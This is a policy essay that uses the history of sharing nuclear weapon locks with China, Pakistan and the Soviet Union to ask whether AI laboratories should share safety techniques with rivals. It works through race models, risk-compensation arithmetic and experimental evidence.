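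Officials in the Bush administration debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan and decided against it. The treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officers also feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons, and they would not show Americans where the weapons were. Pakistan said it had developed coded controls of its own.

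The pattern of which technologies Pakistan received and which it did not supports Ding's theory fairly well. Pakistan could use night-vision goggles without anyone sharing how its bomb works, but a modern PAL has to fit inside the bomb, and neither government trusted the other enough to share the design details this requires.

### The objections and the replies

The fear that sharing would reveal weapon designs was reasonable for complex devices. An American who explains how to build a lock deep inside a warhead may reveal how American warheads are built, and the foreign engineer has to describe the weapon it will go into. Those who favoured sharing replied that a country could share principles and leave the engineering to the other side, as McNaughton had done, but this works less well as the locks improve.

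Hecker's own account points to a subtler version of the worry. Contact that passes on tacit knowledge about safety can evidently pass on tacit knowledge about weapons too. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about American secrets than about how American laboratories do science, because secrets go out of date quickly and methods last. China later rebuilt the CAEP on American lines, with its own graduate school to preserve the know-how of the generation that had tested bombs. Hecker answers that China would have risen anyway, and that the visits gave Americans an unprecedented look at its programme. Three of the five people Los Alamos sent to Lop Nur in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis.

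Legal objections to sharing could be real, as with Pakistan, or an excuse, as the Energy Department's answer to China seems to have been. Governments that wanted to share usually managed to. They declassified the general idea so that the Soviet Union could have it, exchanged careful questions and answers with France, and signed an agreement with Russia.

Opponents of helping Pakistan also argued that it would reward proliferation. Another country might decide that a bomb was worth having if it saw Pakistan test one, suffer sanctions for a few years and then receive $100 million of equipment. Agnew disagreed and thought any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with the locks. Governments rarely build a bomb to get this kind of help, and a country that is refused it still has the bomb. The objection is stronger against money and public recognition, which a government might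 want for their own sake, than against technical advice.

Locks can also make it easier to deploy weapons. A cautious government that stores warheads apart from missiles, with both in a few guarded places, might feel able to send complete weapons to units near a border once they have locks. There is some evidence of this risk compensation in America's own history, where PALs helped make it acceptable to leave thousands of bombs at bases in Europe. A foreign country would be more likely to react in the same way if it had kept its warheads apart mainly because it feared its own officers, since a lock removes that reason, than if it feared theft or wanted to reassure its neighbours.

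The recipient's fear of hidden switches is perhaps the hardest to address, because even an honest supplier can't easily prove that a sealed device contains nothing extra. The best answer is again to share a design that the recipient can build and inspect for itself. But sharing a design instead of a device can make the transfer less useful. Pakistan would have had to develop the complicated parts alone, with little of the American engineers' tacit knowledge.

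### How far this applies to AI

McNaughton could describe PALs because the government owned them. AI companies own most of the best methods for controlling their models, so an American official who wanted a Chinese laboratory to have one would first have to persuade an American company to share it. The company would be helping a commercial competitor, a problem Los Alamos never had. But the company has more legal freedom than a weapons scientist. It can normally publish a method without anyone's permission, so it does not need negative guidance.

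The nuclear record is most encouraging for AI safeguards that can be separated from the model, as a lock can from a bomb. A company can describe a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a central system for halting a model, without describing how it trained the model. Another laboratory can then build its own version, as Soviet engineers could build their own lock. Much of alignment is different because methods such as training on human feedback are inseparable from what makes the model useful.

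Measures that prevent weapons accidents often reduce performance. Insensitive explosive, for example, makes a warhead heavier. The United States could share such measures with little fear of making a rival's bombs more powerful. When an alignment technique makes an AI system more capable, its owner has a reason to withhold it, even if nobody mentions national advantage. Safety methods that slow a model down or make it refuse more often are better candidates for sharing, although a rival will be less eager to use them.

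Schemes that sort AI techniques by risk mostly do so by how much capability a technique would give away. Ding's theory adds another factor, which is how much contact a rival would need in order to use the technique. A rival could adopt a format for reporting incidents from a document alone. An interpretability method may depend on settings, failed runs and a sense of when a result is misleading, most of which never get into the paper. Publishing such a method may therefore give a rival less of an advantage than officials fear, but also less protection than supporters of publication hope for.

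AI researchers can pass on know-how in ways that weapons engineers could not. Anyone can copy working code exactly, and a laboratory with enough computing power can run a published method hundreds of times until it learns what the paper left out. DeepSeek's quick success with reasoning models suggests that a strong laboratory may not need much help. Smaller developers probably have more trouble filling in the missing details because they have less money to spend on failed runs, and they may be the ones most in need of safety methods.

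American export law could make this gap harder to close, because it can still cover unwritten know-how after a paper is public. Tighter rules would restrict the personal contact that complex transfers depend on, but not the published papers.

A scandal could also end an exchange between American and Chinese AI laboratories, as one ended the nuclear exchange. If someone stole a model's weights, Congress would probably also suspect the alignment researchers who had met their Chinese counterparts that year. The nuclear exchanges that lasted were mostly between civilian institutes and universities, which had fewer secrets to lose. Hecker resumed work with the CAEP's experts only after he had moved to Stanford. Senator Hawley's bill would have blocked similar exchanges on AI.

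## Whether sharing safety knowledge makes a race safer

The main theoretical objection to giving a rival safety knowledge is risk compensation. An AI developer that receives a better safety technique might use it to move faster and have as many accidents as before. Coded locks, for example, may have made it easier for the United States to leave thousands of nuclear bombs at European bases. In the condition for publishing, Δp × H > L + M, risk compensation could reduce Δp to zero or even make it negative.

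Economists and political scientists have studied this question with mathematical models of technology races. Only a few of those models include safety knowledge that can reach both sides. The rest are about capabilities, warnings or the release of finished AI models.

### A numerical illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's chance of causing an accident is x/k, where x is its haste and k is the quality of its safety technique. The developer with the better technique has a 10 percent chance. Its rival, with x = 0.2 and k = 1, has a 20 percent chance. If one developer's accident doesn't affect the likelihood of the other's, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. Sharing the technique doubles the rival's k from 1 to 2.

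| | Rival's x | Rival's k | Rival's chance | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.2 | 1 | 20% | 28% |
| After sharing, same haste | 0.2 | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Rival doubles its haste | 0.4 | 2 | 20% | 28% |
| Rival goes faster still | 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 32.5% |

Sharing reduces the danger only if the rival's haste rises by a smaller factor than the quality of its technique.

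How much faster the rival goes depends on what it gains from haste. Suppose each doubling of haste is worth the same amount to it, so that its gain is v ln x, and an accident costs it A. It will choose x to maximise

v ln x − A(x/k).

The rival's best choice is x = vk/A, which gives an accident chance of v/A whatever the value of k, so the rival turns the whole improvement into speed. A rival already going as fast as it can cannot raise x, so it would keep the whole improvement as safety. If a tiny lead decides the race, extra speed may be worth so much that the last row of the table applies to the rival.

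### Races in which safety is only a choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

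Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and would now win less safely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

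as long as µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50 percent. Five teams raise it to 80 percent, while halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

If the two teams in the first example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that such knowledge can also reduce competition. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability and harder when they discover they are close.

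Every team in *Racing to the Precipice* already knows how to be perfectly safe and only has to accept being slower, so no team can learn a safety technique from another. The model therefore can't show whether sharing techniques helps, though it suggests that a safety paper could do harm by revealing how advanced its authors are. But Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, and less enmity lowers the risk in every version of their model.

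### When better safety brings more haste

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), addresses the question much more directly because its model lets the technology become safer for both sides. Two states learn about a technology in three steps. At any time, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at the second step can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states. The reason to wait is that deployment at the third step carries no risk of disaster.

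In one example, enmity between two states is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent both wait. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back, and the overall risk of disaster would rise. Research that cut the chance nearly to zero would make everyone safer.

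In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research is more likely to make a race safer when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would deploy dangerous technology anyway and the research has less room to make them less cautious. Enmity itself never makes the race safer in the model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the improvement in safety is large, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safe so that states choose it instead. They assume that states settle on the least dangerous of the stable outcomes available to them, which real rivals may fail to do.

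A related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues has companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. Modeling Cooperation writes in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the entire safety benefit of an alignment breakthrough that all the companies learn about. Each could use the breakthrough to build the same system more safely, but competition pushes them to build a more powerful one. Companies already near their maximum performance have little room to do this, so a breakthrough makes them safer. The total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

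The two models probably differ on this because the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* choose between only a few options, so a small improvement can move a state from waiting to deploying. A company that adjusts its performance gradually makes no such sudden switch. Deciding whether to put AI into a weapon for the first time looks more like the states' choice, while deciding how long to test the next chatbot looks more like the companies'.

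### How close the race is

Sharing a safety technique that also speeds development helps a rival catch up, which can make the race safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is high, a state that is somewhat behind but still has a real chance of winning will gamble on technology it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little to deploy, it would have stayed out of the race, so helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous.

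The table above leaves out the possibility that the leader also reacts. Suppose the rival receives the technique and both developers then increase their speed by 50 percent. Each has a 15 percent chance of an accident, and the chance of at least one is back to about 28 percent, although neither has doubled its speed. A leader that had planned to use its lead for safety work would also have less of a lead to use.

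In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager asked whether a leader could stop a race by deliberately sharing capabilities. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the other state an older one that it has already tested. The other state stops its own research, and the gap between them stays the same. Both benefit because only the leader is now trying out new technology. If either cheats, they go back to racing.

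In one numerical example, this bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the state behind would rather try to win. If it is three or more, the leader doesn't fear its rival enough to share. Sharing knowledge can work where paying money would not, because the state behind keeps learning and can credibly threaten to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

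Stafford and Trager did not model investment in safety, so their result is little help in judging whether alignment methods reduce accidents. It is relevant to using those methods in bargaining with a rival. A single method is hard to trade, but a promise of regular updates would give both sides a reason to keep their word, provided the rival valued the updates enough to make concessions for them.

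### When better safety slows the race

A more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a reason to expect the opposite of risk compensation. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold representing the state of alignment research rises at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

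Take the simplest case, in which the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. Let G be the rate at which both firms' profits grow if they advance together at top speed. Two firms that start level with the threshold then earn more by keeping to it than by racing past it if

λ > (1 − g)G.

If G is 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, λ has to be above 5 percent a year. If it moves at 80 percent of the top speed, λ only has to be above 2 percent, because the firms give up less through restraint when they do not have to slow down much.

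This suggests that whether a technique favours restraint or racing depends on what it does. A technique that lets firms safely build more capable systems raises the threshold, and faster progress of this kind favours restraint. A technique that only makes a disaster less likely above the threshold lowers λ, which favours racing. Many real techniques would do some of both.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may race even when restraint would benefit them. Racing and restraint are both stable over a range of λ, and racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms. No one in the model decides whether to share safety knowledge, since the threshold rises by itself and protects both firms.

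Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, looked at a laboratory that does have to decide, though what it publishes is a warning and not a technique. The laboratory has found proof that its model can do something dangerous. If it publishes the proof, defenders can fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of an accident by σ. But a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. Let p be the chance of that, d the accident risk it would add, A the cost of an accident to the laboratory and J its commercial loss. If preventing accidents is its only reward for speaking, it will publish only when

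Aσ > p(Ad + J).

Since J is not negative, this implies σ > pd, so the warnings that such a laboratory publishes make accidents less likely even after the rival reacts. This is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy, because it may then publish when σ is smaller than pd. Similar reasoning applies to safety techniques. A company that publishes a technique only to prevent accidents has a strong reason to think first about how its rivals will use it, though it may guess wrong.

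### Evidence that developers trade safety for speed

Much of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road traffic. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, who studied seat-belt laws in American states, found that belts saved lives and saw no significant sign of more careless driving. Modeling Cooperation says that compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety technology without eliminating it, but expects competition to make compensation worse in AI, where developers can lose a market to a faster rival.

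In the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an AI race in pairs. Players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. If people compensate for risk, those facing a lower maximum should have chosen unsafe development more often.

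The planned comparison, between the groups with 60 and 90 percent maximums, found no difference in risk-taking. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind tended to have the same effect. If laboratories behaved like this, a shared safety technique would do little to speed them up, and news of a rival's progress would do much more. However, players risked only their own winnings, and the findings about opponents came from an unplanned analysis. The group with the 10 percent maximum also seemed to take more risks than the other two.

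The behaviour of AI companies is even harder to interpret. Haotian Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. OpenAI sped up because of a rival's progress, and no safety technique was involved. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is more relevant, since the public version's strong safeguards probably allowed a wider release than the company would otherwise have risked, which may have been a sensible use of them. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers take more risk after receiving a safety technique from a competitor.

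Racers might also become hardly any less cautious when safety techniques are shared. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to AGI, racers deploy early as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe would be, so they have no caution left to lose. If real racers behave this way, the race is very dangerous, but sharing safety techniques is more useful.

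### Who waits when something is withheld

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay*, a 2026 paper, has no race in it. Commey compared ways of releasing a finished model's weights, so the knowledge at stake is capability. Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get a substitute, by stealing it, building their own or using a foreign one. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still has none after t years is

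e^(−λt).

Commey's starting values for the annual rate of finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, the attackers have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50 percent chance, so withholding the model delays the defenders more. Withholding it may still be the right decision, because this also keeps the model from less skilled criminals who would never have found a substitute.

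Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders early access before a public release in 31.3 percent, keeping the model under the company's control in 18.3 percent, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These figures are not probabilities. When Commey changed the range of assumptions, the share for company control ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 percent.

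Early access for defenders works only if they act quickly. In one example, defenders take an average of two years to put protections in place, while attackers find a substitute in an average of three months. A year of exclusive access then gives the defenders only an 11 percent chance of being ready first. A laboratory that shows a new jailbreak to a few trusted companies before publishing it has the same problem.

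The same arithmetic applies to safety techniques. Suppose a large Chinese laboratory would rediscover a technique at a rate of 1.5 a year and a small developer at 0.3 (both rates are invented). After a year of secrecy, the large laboratory would have a 22 percent chance of still lacking the technique, and the small developer a 74 percent chance. Commey counts an adversary's access to a model as harmful, but a rival's use of a safety technique may prevent an accident. Secrecy could therefore do harm by delaying the large laboratory as well as the small developer.

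### What the models leave out

The race models are about accidents. Some include enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success would be, but in these models a shared technique never makes that success worse. In practice, a better alignment method could make it worse by giving a hostile government a weapon it can control more reliably. Suppose the country that holds the method would lose $500 billion if at least one accident happened. If sharing the method cuts the chance of that from 28 to 19 percent, the reduction is worth $45 billion to the country, and sharing is worthwhile only if the extra misuse and the lost advantage cost less than that.

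Most of the models also have only two racers. If the holder in the illustration had four rivals like the first, the chance of at least one accident would be 63 percent. Publishing the technique to all four would cut that to 41 percent if none of them sped up, a reduction of 22 percentage points, compared with 9 with one rival. But having more rivals may also make racers hurry more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

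Few models of safety sharing include the suspicion that secrecy can cause. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm would stop if it believed the other would stop too, but it learns of the other's decision late and suspects that the other may never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until there is a disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hiding new capabilities also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

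These results seem to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk. But the teams in that paper's model choose their precautions only once, so they can't reward each other's restraint. Real laboratories make new choices every few months and can respond to what they see their rivals doing. A government that hides its laboratories' safety work makes it harder for a rival to tell whether those laboratories are being careful. That government could still disclose how capable its laboratories' models are without publishing any techniques.

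Finally, people on the holder's own side may find flaws in the published technique or improve it. Suppose their work makes it a quarter more effective for everyone. In the illustration, the holder and the rival would then each have an 8 percent chance of an accident, and the chance of at least one would be about 15 percent instead of 19. The rival could raise its haste from 0.2 to about 0.54, instead of 0.4, before the danger returned to its original level.
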